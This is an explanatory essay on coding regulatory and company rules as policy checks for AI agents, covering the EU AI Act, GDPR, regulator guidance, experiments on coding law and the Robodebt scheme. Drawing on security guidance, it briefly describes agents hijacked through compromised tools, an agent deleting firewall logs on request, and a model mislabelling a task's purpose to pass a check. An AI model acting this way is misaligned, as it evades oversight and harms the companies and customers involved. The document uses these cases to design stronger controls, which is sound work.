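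A company that turns a regulator's requirement into a coded check will lose some accuracy. For example, a speed limit of 60 km/h allows a driver to do 60 in thick fog and forbids 65 on an empty road at noon. The company could add a condition for fog, but it would then have to define fog.

Harry Surden, a law professor and former software engineer, argued in *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (2011) that legal uncertainty varies widely between settings. Where lawyers can reliably predict how a provision will apply, a computer can apply it too. On this view, even a vague standard has cases with predictable outcomes. A company can code those cases and escalate the rest, without having to decide whether the whole regulation is codable.

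But the code must also recognise which cases are predictable. A park gate could refuse cars, admit pedestrians and call an attendant for anything else. It would then refer a delivery robot to the attendant, even if the gate's designer never thought of robots. In a company, each such case adds to the queue of escalated actions. Predictions can also go out of date. If a court rejects the accepted reading of a provision, the code will keep applying the old reading until somebody updates it.

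### Which duties a check can decide

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that only emails reports to consultants would probably not count as high-risk. TechTarget points out that a policy engine can't classify systems this way, because doing so requires judging what the system is for and where it operates.

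The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law delayed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. TechTarget's date of 2 August 2026 is out of date, and many other articles also suggest an earlier start. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018 and covers any agent that handles the personal data of a company's EU customers, whatever the agent's risk class.

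The table sorts several duties from the two laws by how much a coded check can contribute.

| Duty | What software can establish | What somebody still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **A check can decide** | | |
| Record events automatically (AI Act, Article 12) | A log entry exists | Which events are relevant |
| Keep logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | The age of a log | Whether the case needs longer |
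| **A check can partly support** | | |
| Have two people confirm a biometric match (Article 14) | Two authorised accounts confirmed it | Whether both people examined it |
| **A check cannot settle** | | |
| Let people oversee the system effectively (Article 14) | A stop command works | Whether oversight is effective |
| Keep to compatible purposes (GDPR, Article 5) | The recorded purposes form an approved pair | Whether they are compatible |

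Article 12 requires a high-risk system to allow "automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. An enforcement point can write a log entry before every action and release the tool call only after the storage system confirms the entry. If the storage system fails, the action doesn't happen. A second entry records the result, and software can raise an alarm if that entry never appears.

Even Article 12 only partly fits in a coded check, because it also requires logs to capture events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. An agent that screens job applicants might log every file it opens but not the reason it ranked one applicant below another, which an investigator would need. Software can confirm that the company logs every field on its list, but a person has to decide which fields belong there.

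Human confirmation is harder to check because a record of it doesn't prove that the person verified anything. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on a match until two people have separately verified it. Both must have the necessary "competence, training and authority". A check can require two different accounts, each with the right role and a current training certificate. It can also flag two confirmations that arrive a second apart. But if the second person trusts the first and waits a minute before clicking, the confirmations will pass both checks even though only one person verified the match. The same limit applies to any rule that requires a manager's approval.

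Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. They need to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and be able to override or stop it. An engineer can test the stop command every night, but the other requirements concern what people understand and how they behave over weeks or months, so checking a single action can't show whether they are met.

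A company could still collect evidence by inserting 200 actions that plainly break the rules into its reviewers' queue over a month and counting how many they refuse. If they refuse 150, they catch about 75% of obvious violations. That is much better evidence than 150,000 approval records, but the Act sets no pass mark, so someone would have to argue that 75% is effective for that use.

### Coding the purpose of data

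Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company that collects personal data for one purpose must not use it for another that is "incompatible" with the first. For example, an online shop might collect addresses to deliver parcels. An agent could use them to resend a lost parcel, look for fraudulent orders, or choose which customers see advertisements for luxury watches. The first use is plainly part of the original purpose, but someone would have to judge whether the other two are compatible with it.

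Article 6 of the GDPR lists factors to weigh, including the link between the original and new purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. It gives no formula for combining them. The customer's consent or a specific law can also permit a new use, and the GDPR makes special allowance for research and statistics.

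An ODI project, which has no results yet, will test whether existing vocabularies can express purpose limitation in code, and whether software can enforce the resulting rules when an agent queries or acts on data. These vocabularies include the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which supplies standard terms for purposes, and the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), which describes permissions, prohibitions and duties. The ODI also plans to review current methods and develop worked examples with practitioners from several industries.

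The vocabularies themselves don't enforce anything. Joshi and colleagues note that ODRL can describe a duty but doesn't say how software should enforce it or track whether someone has fulfilled it. A company would need to connect the vocabulary to an engine, perhaps with a rule like this one in Rego:

```
package data_use

default allow := false

allow if {
    some use in data.approved_uses
    use.collected_for == input.record.purpose
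    use.used_for == input.task.purpose
}
```

The engine compares the purpose recorded with the data to the purpose of the agent's task, and allows the action only if the pair appears in the table "approved_uses". The privacy officer might allow data collected for delivery to be used for delivery and fraud prevention, but not for advertising. All the legal judgement goes into writing the table, and the rule only checks whether a pair is listed. With 30 purposes, there are 870 ways to collect data for one purpose and reuse it for another. The officer needn't consider them all, because the engine refuses unlisted pairs, but some of those refusals will block uses that should be allowed.

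The task's purpose, like a file's label, should come from a system and not from the model, which could label an advertising campaign "customer service". The task can still change direction after it starts, even if the system that assigns it supplies the purpose. One result is what the ODI calls purpose drift, which means transforming, combining or repurposing data for uses beyond the original one.

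Combined data is especially hard to handle. Suppose the shop may use addresses for delivery and fraud prevention, and support chats for customer service and fraud prevention. If an agent merges the two, a cautious rule would allow the result only for fraud prevention, the one purpose they share. After several merges, the sources may have no purpose in common. The engine would then refuse every use of the merged data, including some that a privacy lawyer would accept.

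### What authorities say about agents

The clearest official support for checking every action comes from security agencies. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends a central policy decision point that verifies an agent's identity and authorisation for each request. The centre wrote the guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency and a co-author, announced it on 1 May.

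In one example from the guidance, a company's customer support agent can look up account details, and the company checks the agent's permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses. Because the agent relies on the earlier "allow" decisions, the attacker can reach sensitive account functions through it, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check on each request could refuse those calls, as long as the policy depends on something the attacker can't control.

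Many of the guidance's other recommendations suit a coded check. An engine can refuse any agent missing from a trusted register, any tool version that isn't on an approved list, and any attempt by an agent to change its own privileges. The agencies also want a human to approve high-impact actions, and system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. But they recommend confirming that the system has correctly understood what the user meant, which requires more than comparing fields.

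This guidance supports advocates of policy-as-code on where to put a check, but it offers less support for the idea that coded checks make agents safe for any kind of work. The agencies tell organisations not to rely on a single security mechanism and to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Kyndryl, by contrast, promises to help customers scale up agents in heavily regulated industries.

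US bank regulators have moved more slowly. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve issued its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It explains how banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets, can manage the risk that their quantitative models are wrong or that staff misuse them. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

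The guidance's definition of a model also excludes deterministic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Most policy engines fit that description, so SR 26-2 covers neither the agent nor the coded rules that restrain it. A conventional statistical classifier that feeds a score to the engine might still count as a model.

Although SR 26-2 excludes agents, it says that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads this to mean that agents remain subject to the same general expectations as the rest of the bank. Including agents would not have created hard rules for them, because SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards. Regulators can still act against a bank whose poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

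By October, the three agencies were asking banks about agents specifically, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They asked what limits banks place on agents, who approves and monitors the agents' actions, whether the bank can audit their decisions, and how it would shut them down. A bank with a policy engine could answer the first question by handing over its rules.

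The OCC (2026) then published a framework for its examiners that calls AI "Super Intelligence", the government's new term. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) dates it to 4 November and describes 16 components, including control testing, and records good enough to reconstruct significant AI actions. The framework creates no new requirements. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC was the first federal bank regulator to issue an AI-specific framework, and its language is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

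The framework's approach to human oversight is closer to Article 14 than to a coded rule. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) says examiners may consider whether people have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Software can confirm a reviewer's authority and record what the screen displayed. But practical ability depends on factors such as workload, and an overloaded reviewer's approvals look the same in the records as careful ones unless the company also logs the time spent.

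NIST is still preparing its standards for AI agents. Joshi and colleagues report that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. They add that existing documents, such as NIST's general framework for managing AI risk, specify what a control should achieve but not how. For example, AIUC-1, a private certification standard, calls for companies to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". A policy engine can block such actions only after the company has decided which actions to authorise.

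Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The authority asks companies to assess risks before deployment and limit the tools and data an agent can reach, which fits a coded check well. It also asks them to choose the points at which a person must approve an action, and to keep people meaningfully accountable. A policy engine can pause an agent at each of those points until someone approves the action, but the company still has to check whether the approvals are meaningful.

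### What a log can prove

A log of coded decisions is much better evidence than a signed handbook. If a customer complains in March about a refund an agent refused in January, the company can rerun the check if it kept the inputs, and can identify the rule responsible and the person who last changed it. These records would also help answer the bank regulators' questions about auditing agents.

The engine's logs are evidence that it applied a rule to the facts it received. The joint guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's tools uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs "appear legitimate" because the actions run under a trusted identity, and this delays detection. A narrower rule might have stopped the payments, but an "allowed" entry in the log doesn't show that the rule was too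 broad.

The guidance also warns that responsibility can be hard to trace when several agents each make part of a decision and keep separate logs. Joshi and colleagues describe a similar problem among people. The product team owns the model, the engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance team owns the policy, and nobody can establish who authorised a disputed decision. A shared log that linked each decision to a named approver of the rule would help with both problems.

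Agents may also damage the log. In another of the guidance's examples, a malicious employee asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding every deletion request until a person has reviewed it. A coded check can enforce both recommendations. AgenticRei, the prototype by Joshi and colleagues, only adds entries to its log, but the log isn't tamper-evident, so an auditor might not notice if somebody with access to the files altered it.

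The log doesn't show whether the rule itself was right. Suppose the shop's agents used delivery addresses for fraud checks 40,000 times last year, and the log shows that every use matched an approved pair. If a data protection authority decides that the two purposes are incompatible, the log is a record of 40,000 breaches. The GDPR requires companies to be able to "demonstrate" compliance. Here, the shop would need the privacy officer's reasons for approving the pair, including how she weighed the factors in Article 6. The log can link to those reasons, but the authority may still find them unconvincing. She might have approved the pair carefully, or she might have made one of the many mistakes people make when turning written rules into code. Authorities could remove some of this doubt by publishing their own rules as code.

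SR 26-2 describes two practices that would suit coded rules, although it doesn't apply to them. One is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what actually happened. The other is "effective challenge", a search for faults by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. For a policy engine, effective challenge could mean having a privacy lawyer who didn't help write the rules compare a random sample of allowed actions with the original regulation.

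Such a sample needs to be large. If the lawyer reads 300 of the million actions allowed in a day and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean nearly 10,000 violations a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, she would have to read about 300,000 actions and find no errors. That is impractical, so she would do better to start with the actions that could cause the most harm. If the fleet sends 20,000 outside emails a day and she finds nothing wrong in a sample of 300, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 200 of that day's emails are bad.

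## Experiments in turning written rules into code

A lawyer who samples an engine's decisions is looking for mistakes that somebody made while turning the regulation into code. Several groups of researchers have studied that step directly by giving people, or more recently language models, a written rule and examining the code they wrote.

### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

A speed limit looks like the easiest law to code. In the study by Struchiner and colleagues, everyone who judged the speeding case gave it the highest rating for a violation. *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment that Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented in 2013, tested whether programmers would agree as readily. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), 52 programmers each wrote a program to detect speeding and issue tickets from the same driving data.

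According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, and they had two weeks. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the researchers supplied a matching set of speed limits. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". For the third group, they wrote a detailed specification, had a computer scientist and an attorney check it, and briefed the students on it in person.

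*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, describes an experiment in which programmers wrote code to issue speeding tickets. Every program used the same speeds and limits, but the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The results differed because the programmers made different choices about whether to count each reading or a whole stretch of speeding as one offence, whether a longer stretch was worse, and how far over the limit a driver could go before it mattered.

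Suppose the car recorded its speed once a second and spent ten minutes over the limit, in four stretches. A program that tickets every reading over the limit would issue 600 tickets, and one that tickets each stretch would issue four. A program that ignores the first 10 mph over the limit might issue none. The actual data included readings that few police officers would punish, such as those from hilly roads where the car went over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

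Lawmakers had never needed to settle these questions, because an officer with a speed gun takes few readings and usually ignores a small excess. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that many laws assume leniency and discretion without saying so. Red-light cameras, for instance, often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which somebody had to choose. Robohub reports that when the researchers asked the students whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she agreed only on condition that she could build in an exception for herself.

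Ars Technica doesn't give separate ticket counts for the groups, so its account doesn't show how much the specification helped. The researchers still recommended a specification and rigorous testing. They also wanted someone with real rule-making authority to make the decisions that the students had made.

The same questions arise for agents whenever a rule involves counting. To limit each agent to 100 outside emails an hour, an engineer has to decide whether "an hour" means a clock hour or any 60-minute period, whether one message to 20 people counts once or 20 times, and whether a retry after a failed delivery counts. An agent that sends 90 emails at 9.50 and another 90 at 10.05 complies if the limit applies to clock hours but breaks the rule if it applies to any 60-minute period.

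### Fifteen tools for one bankruptcy law

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, used a harder text and recorded more than 100 hours of screen activity and conversation as teams coded it. Bankruptcy in the United States can cancel many debts, and the text was an excerpt from the law that lists exceptions. These include debts from fraud, child support, alimony and student loans, though a court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Each team had to build a web page that asks someone about their situation and predicts whether the excerpt applies.

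The 25 participants were 19 computer scientists and six second- or third-year law students with some professional legal experience. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

Part of the excerpt is undisputed. Courts look at each debt separately, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan needs an answer about each. Only two of the 15 tools gave complete and correct advice on all three kinds of debt.

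| Team | Tools built | Tools with wrong or incomplete advice |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists only | 9 | 8 |
| Computer scientist and legal expert | 6 | 5 |

Several teams concluded that a person could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One pair said this didn't seem right but was what they thought the text meant. Other tools stopped asking questions as soon as the user reported owing child support, so a user who also had a student loan never learned that it might be cancelled.

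In the mixed teams, the legal experts made no errors when they discussed the law directly, but mistakes arose when they handed their designs to the programmers. Most wrote an outline of questions and answers. The outlines often left out what the tool should do after a "yes" or for someone with two kinds of debt, so the programmer had to guess. When one legal expert noticed that the tool was skipping a question, the programmer pointed to the outline and said any problem must be there, and they changed nothing. In half of the mixed teams, the legal expert took no part in testing the finished tool.

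"Undue hardship" has open texture, and the courts have developed two tests for it. Most courts follow the stricter one, Brunner. It requires debtors to prove that they couldn't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have made a good-faith effort to repay. The more lenient test lets a judge weigh all the circumstances.

None of the nine teams without a legal expert recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six asked users whether repayment would cause them undue hardship. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, which concerns hardship to employers, and one left the exception out and treated every student loan as permanent.

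All six legal experts saw that "minimal standard of living" was ambiguous, but five resolved the ambiguity by making the standard stricter than the one judges apply. Many replaced the phrase with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. In one tool, users had to say whether they would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, although judges have allowed debtors more than that, including a television or a pet. The sixth expert refused to code the phrase and had the tool send users to a lawyer.

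A poverty line is easy to code because it is a number, which probably explains much of this. If a permission is coded too strictly, a policy engine blocks actions it should allow. Some of the rules that Sankar and colleagues and Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested were also too strict. Escher and colleagues suspect that coding may regularly make vague rules stricter, but they leave the question to further research.

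The teams didn't notice their errors. The computer scientists were confident in the results and had spent a median of 6.92 minutes researching the law, compared with 30.67 minutes for the legal experts.

| Would let people use the tool to | Computer scientists | Legal experts |
|---|---|---|
| Get legal advice from a website | 16 of 19 | 4 of 6 |
| Decide court cases | 15 of 19 | 0 of 6 |

Two of the computer scientists who refused to let their tools decide cases had discussed the law at length with their partners. One of the two was on the only mixed team that built a correct tool.

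Escher and colleagues warn against applying these results to companies with large budgets, long schedules and professional engineering standards. They think the study conditions best resemble software development at non-profit organisations and weekend hackathons. The participants were mostly students, and nobody required them to write systematic tests. Sessions lasted no more than five hours, but time wasn't the constraint, since every team finished early. The study also covers only US law, which depends heavily on earlier court decisions.

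The comparison between teams with and without a legal expert is also very weak. One of the six teams with an expert succeeded, so the true success rate for such teams could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The experiment therefore can't show that legal experts make no difference, but it does show that a team with one can still get an undisputed point of law wrong.

### Three coders and one Copyright Act

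Even people with legal training can write different code for the same law. For *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on coding legislation, to separately code parts of Australia's Copyright Act. They used Turnip, a language that has symbols for obligations, permissions, prohibitions and exemptions. A coder defines terms that can be true or false, such as "is a computer program", then combines them into if-then rules.

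In the first week, the three coded four exceptions to copyright infringement, for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They couldn't communicate with one another. In the second week, they met for two hours to draw up a shared list of terms, then coded three different sections. They had up to 7.5 hours for coding each week.

To compare two coders, the researchers divided the number of terms both had used by the average number of terms they had written. If one coder writes 60 terms, another writes 40, and they share 10, the similarity is 10 divided by 50, or 20%. The researchers compared rules the same way. They then repeated the comparison after standardising names and tenses, removing words such as "the", and repairing rules that wouldn't run.

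| Average similarity between coders | Week 1 | Week 2, with agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms, after clean-up | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise from 4.27% to 57.64% is less impressive than it looks, because in the second week the coders worked from a list they had written together. The rules are a better test of whether they read the Act in the same way, and almost none matched until the researchers had tidied them. Witt and colleagues also point out that the results don't generalise to other coders, because the study had three participants and used different sections each week.

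Some mismatches were harmless. One coder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another may split it in two, without affecting any decision. Other mismatches might change the outcome. The Act protects fair dealing for "research or study". One coder treated the phrase as a single term, while another wrote eight narrower terms that kept research and study apart, as an Australian court had done. The Act also lists five matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider when judging whether a use is fair. Two coders recorded these as obligations, and the third recorded them as ordinary facts. In the rules that Witt and colleagues print, only one coder mentions how much of the work a person copied.

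High similarity would not prove the code correct, since three people can share a misreading. Witt and colleagues therefore propose a separate legal check, in which coders read each section in the context of the whole Act, consider its purpose, and test the code against decided cases. They ran only preliminary tests against cases. When a term was too vague to code, the participants marked it with an asterisk for a person to interpret. A policy engine could similarly refer an action to a person whenever its decision depended on a marked term.

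A company could have two engineers independently code the same handbook rule in Cedar, using one agreed description of the company's data, and then compare the two versions' decisions rather than their text. Cedar's analysis tool could find requests on which the versions disagree, and the company could ask the person who wrote the handbook how the rule should treat each one. The method would miss any misreading the engineers shared, and it would double the coding work. *Explainability by design* (2025), which measured the effort people spent coding legal texts, forecasts the time required from the coder's knowledge of law and coding, the length of the text, and the length of its chains of cross-references. A handbook rule that refers to a security policy, which in turn refers to a regulation, will therefore take longer to code than its length suggests.

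### Language models as translators

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) observes that analysts, auditors and managers usually understand access requirements best and can express them in ordinary language. But they often can't write Rego. The paper's system uses a language model to find the sentences in a document that state an access rule, identify who may do what to which resource, and generate and check the Rego.

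Researchers have judged translations of written rules into code by whether the code runs, whether it passes a set of tests, and whether an expert finds it faithful to the original text. A translation can pass the first two checks and fail the third.

Getting code to run has become much easier. In an exploratory study, *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a version of ChatGPT-4 from January 2024 translated four legal statements and at one point relied on a programming interface that didn't exist. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) avoids such mistakes by having the model fill in a small fixed template. A grammar prevents the model from producing anything else, and an ordinary compiler builds the policy from the template. Every output compiles, but the model could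 still put the wrong department in a correctly formed template.

Tests catch some errors of meaning. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts a translation as correct only if the Rego compiles, satisfies a style checker, and passes both positive and negative tests. This standard is sensible, but it depends on the choice of tests. A faulty translation of the customer-data rule for outgoing email could meet it if nobody tested a message with customer details pasted in.

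The paper on template-filling cites an experiment in which the developers of an earlier system, Text2NGAC, planted errors in correct policies and ran five tests on them. The tests caught 9.2% of the errors. Suppose a model translates 1,000 policies and makes an error in 200 of them. If those errors were as hard to catch as the planted ones, the tests would catch about 18 and miss the other 182. The error rate among policies that passed would be 18.5%, only slightly below the original 20%.

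*Code-as-Auditor* (2026) turns regulations into executable code and has a model repeatedly check and correct the result. It beat competing systems by 3.1 to 12.3 points on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both false alarms and missed cases. This is good evidence that the method outperforms its rivals, but the lead doesn't show how often the code departs from the regulation.

In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), experts reviewed a model's translation of Article 6 of the GDPR into PROLEG, a language for legal rules. Article 6 sets out when a company may lawfully process personal data. The model recovered much of the article's structure, but it divided content inconsistently between main rules and sub-rules, reconstructed clauses that the text only presupposes, and simplified or added conditions in ways that changed the scope of important terms. The paper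 concludes that expert validation is essential. Its evaluation is qualitative, so it gives no error rate to compare with those of human coders.

Experts miss errors too. In the Wolfram study, one expert judged all four translations alone and noticed three failures only while preparing the paper for publication. Current models are far better at programming than the one in that study, but their code may not be easier to review, because a wrong condition is harder to spot in tidy code that runs.

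| Standard | Error it would catch in the email rule | Error that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | A misspelt keyword | The rule allows every email |
| The code passes its tests | The rule ignores the label "customer" | The rule allows a pasted summary, which nobody tested |
| An expert judges it faithful | The rule allows a pasted summary, if the expert notices | The expert and the coder share a misreading |

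*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts rules from legislation, receives structured criticism and revises the rules until their quality stops changing. A conventional program then applies them the same way every time. The paper calls rule writing the bottleneck and doesn't claim to have shown that a model can reliably capture what the legislator meant.

### Remedies

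Worked cases have the best evidence behind them. Escher and colleagues found the 13 faulty bankruptcy tools by inventing debtors with different combinations of debts and checking the advice each debtor received. Every team had tested its own tool and missed the errors. Three kinds of debt give only eight combinations, so a lawyer could have checked them all in a few minutes. In the closing survey, one of the computer scientists suggested a similar check, and was happy for a court to use the tool if a lawyer checked each of its ten or so outcomes.

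Test cases should come from somebody other than the programmer. A programmer who believes that owing child support decides the outcome has no reason to test a debtor who also has a student loan. Checking every combination of facts soon becomes impossible, because a rule that depends on ten yes-or-no facts has 1,024 combinations and one that depends on 20 has more than a million. A company would have to choose which cases to test, and could start with past complaints, disputed decisions and the actions its engine has escalated.

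Agreeing on terms in advance takes little time, and it gave the Australian coders a common vocabulary. For the email rule, the privacy officer and the engineers might spend two hours deciding what counts as "customer data" and who counts as "outside the company". But the Australian coders' rules still differed after their meeting, so it would also help to agree on how the rule applies to a dozen sample cases.

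Only one team that paired a legal expert with a programmer succeeded, and it worked differently from the other mixed teams. The legal expert read court decisions aloud and returned to the law several times, the programmer asked questions, and the expert learned enough about the code to write the final design as a series of "if" and "else" statements. The other successful team had no lawyer. One of its two programmers looked up the excerpt, found an explanation from the National Consumer Law Center, a non-profit, and talked the other out of a misreading. In both teams, people questioned each other's understanding instead of dividing up the work. Two teams are too few to prove that this caused their success, but the habit would be easy to copy.

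None of these experiments tested having the rule's author review the code. Shay and her co-authors came close to recommending this when they asked for somebody with rule-making authority. Such a review is rarely possible with statutes, because a legislature doesn't inspect code, and Witt and colleagues note that Australian courts can't advise on what a law means until there is an actual dispute. But a company can usually ask the privacy officer who wrote the rule to review the code.

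The template-filling method includes back-translation, which turns the finished policy back into ordinary language so that a reviewer can compare it with the original. For the email rule, the result might be "Block any email to another domain if the attached file is labelled 'customer' and nobody has approved it." That sounds so much like the handbook that she might well accept it. She would be much more likely to notice that the policy allows the pasted summary if she saw four sample emails with the engine's decision on each.

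### From statutes to company rules

Similar errors occurred in the coded rules for agents in *Write Once, Check Many*, even though its customer-service policies were much simpler than the bankruptcy law. But the error rates from the experiments on statutes may not apply to company rules. Experienced engineers with several weeks and a proper test suite should do better than students in an afternoon, and many company rules depend on facts already recorded in the company's own systems, whereas a bankruptcy court would have to establish the facts from evidence.

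Company rules have disadvantages too. No body of court decisions settles what a handbook means, and whoever wrote it may have been in a hurry. A person answers the bankruptcy tools' questions and might notice one that makes no sense, but a policy engine reads its answers from a record, so nobody is there to catch the mistake.

A company can, however, change the written rule when the code can't follow it. The privacy officer could replace "customer data" in the handbook with "any file from the customer database, and any message from an agent that has opened one during the same task". An engineer could code that almost word for word. The new rule would forbid some harmless emails, but staff could read it and know what the engine would do. A company can only do this with its own rules. If the privacy officer narrowed the meaning of an "incompatible" purpose in the same way, the engine would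 match the handbook, but the company could still breach the GDPR.

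## Governments that ran legal rules as software

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used software to identify people who had been overpaid social security benefits and demand the money back. The scheme, known as Robodebt, was unlawful even though the software followed its specification. A public inquiry (the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023) and two court judgments have since documented how it worked and why it lasted so long.

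### A fortnightly test and a yearly average

Australian law applied the income test for benefits to each fortnight. Murphy (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved the first settlement over the scheme, explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* that someone with irregular work could be entitled to a different amount each fortnight. People therefore had to report their income every fortnight.

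Robodebt took a person's earnings from tax office records, which covered periods longer than a fortnight, and spread them evenly over the fortnights in each period. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the two didn't match, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the figures. If the person didn't send enough evidence by the deadline, the system treated the average as their real income, recalculated the benefit and demanded repayment of the difference.

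Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight (these rates are invented). A café lists a casual worker as an employee all year, but she works only in the first 13 fortnights. She claims the benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no income.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$1,000 | A$0 |
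| Income assumed by averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the assumed income | None claimed | A$300 |
| Debt demanded | None | A$200 |

Her reports and the tax record of A$13,000 are both correct, but the system bills her for A$2,600 (13 payments of A$200) that she doesn't owe.

Suppose a colleague earned A$500 every fortnight of the year and falsely reported no income while claiming. He really would owe A$2,600. His tax record and reports are identical to hers, so no calculation using only those two sources could distinguish the two cases. The court's 2021 declaration reflected this by holding a debt invalid if the government had relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a steady income.

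People with irregular work were the most exposed to errors. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the Royal Commission, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to get a wrong result, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. The letters gave people a chance to correct the result, but Murphy notes that they often struggled to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier. Without those records, the system in effect treated its estimate of their income as proven.

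### Warnings before and after launch

Government lawyers had raised the problem before the scheme existed. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving a second settlement, quotes the Royal Commission's account. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that the law was based on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. In February 2015, the department that would run the scheme told ministers that, according to Social Services, the law would have to change. By 3 March, the proposal drafted for Cabinet didn't mention averaging or any legal risk and stated that no new legislation was required. Cabinet approved the scheme, and the government expected the budget package containing it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

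So the software carried out the averaging step as designed. A test comparing the program with its specification would have passed, and an auditor who reran any of the decisions would have got the same debt. The Royal Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law's provisions for calculating income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking regulator.

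People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. By 30 May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 decisions, according to Murphy. The government did not stop the practice or ask a court to rule on it. Whiteford also warned about averaging in 2017, and recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". The government did not concede that a debt based on averaging was invalid until 27 November 2019, in a test case.

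By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Some of the debts it raised in other ways were sound. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action received nothing from the first settlement, many because the government had worked out their debts from payslips and bank statements.

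The government promised to refund what it had recovered through averaging and paid a further A$112 million under the 2021 settlement. The second settlement adds as much as A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. Beach expects the last payments in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began. He refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The new settlement covers people close to those who died who developed a psychiatric illness as a result.

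In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry, later established how much officials had been told and made thousands of documents public. Members of the class action used those documents to allege that named officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. The government settled, so no court has tried those allegations.

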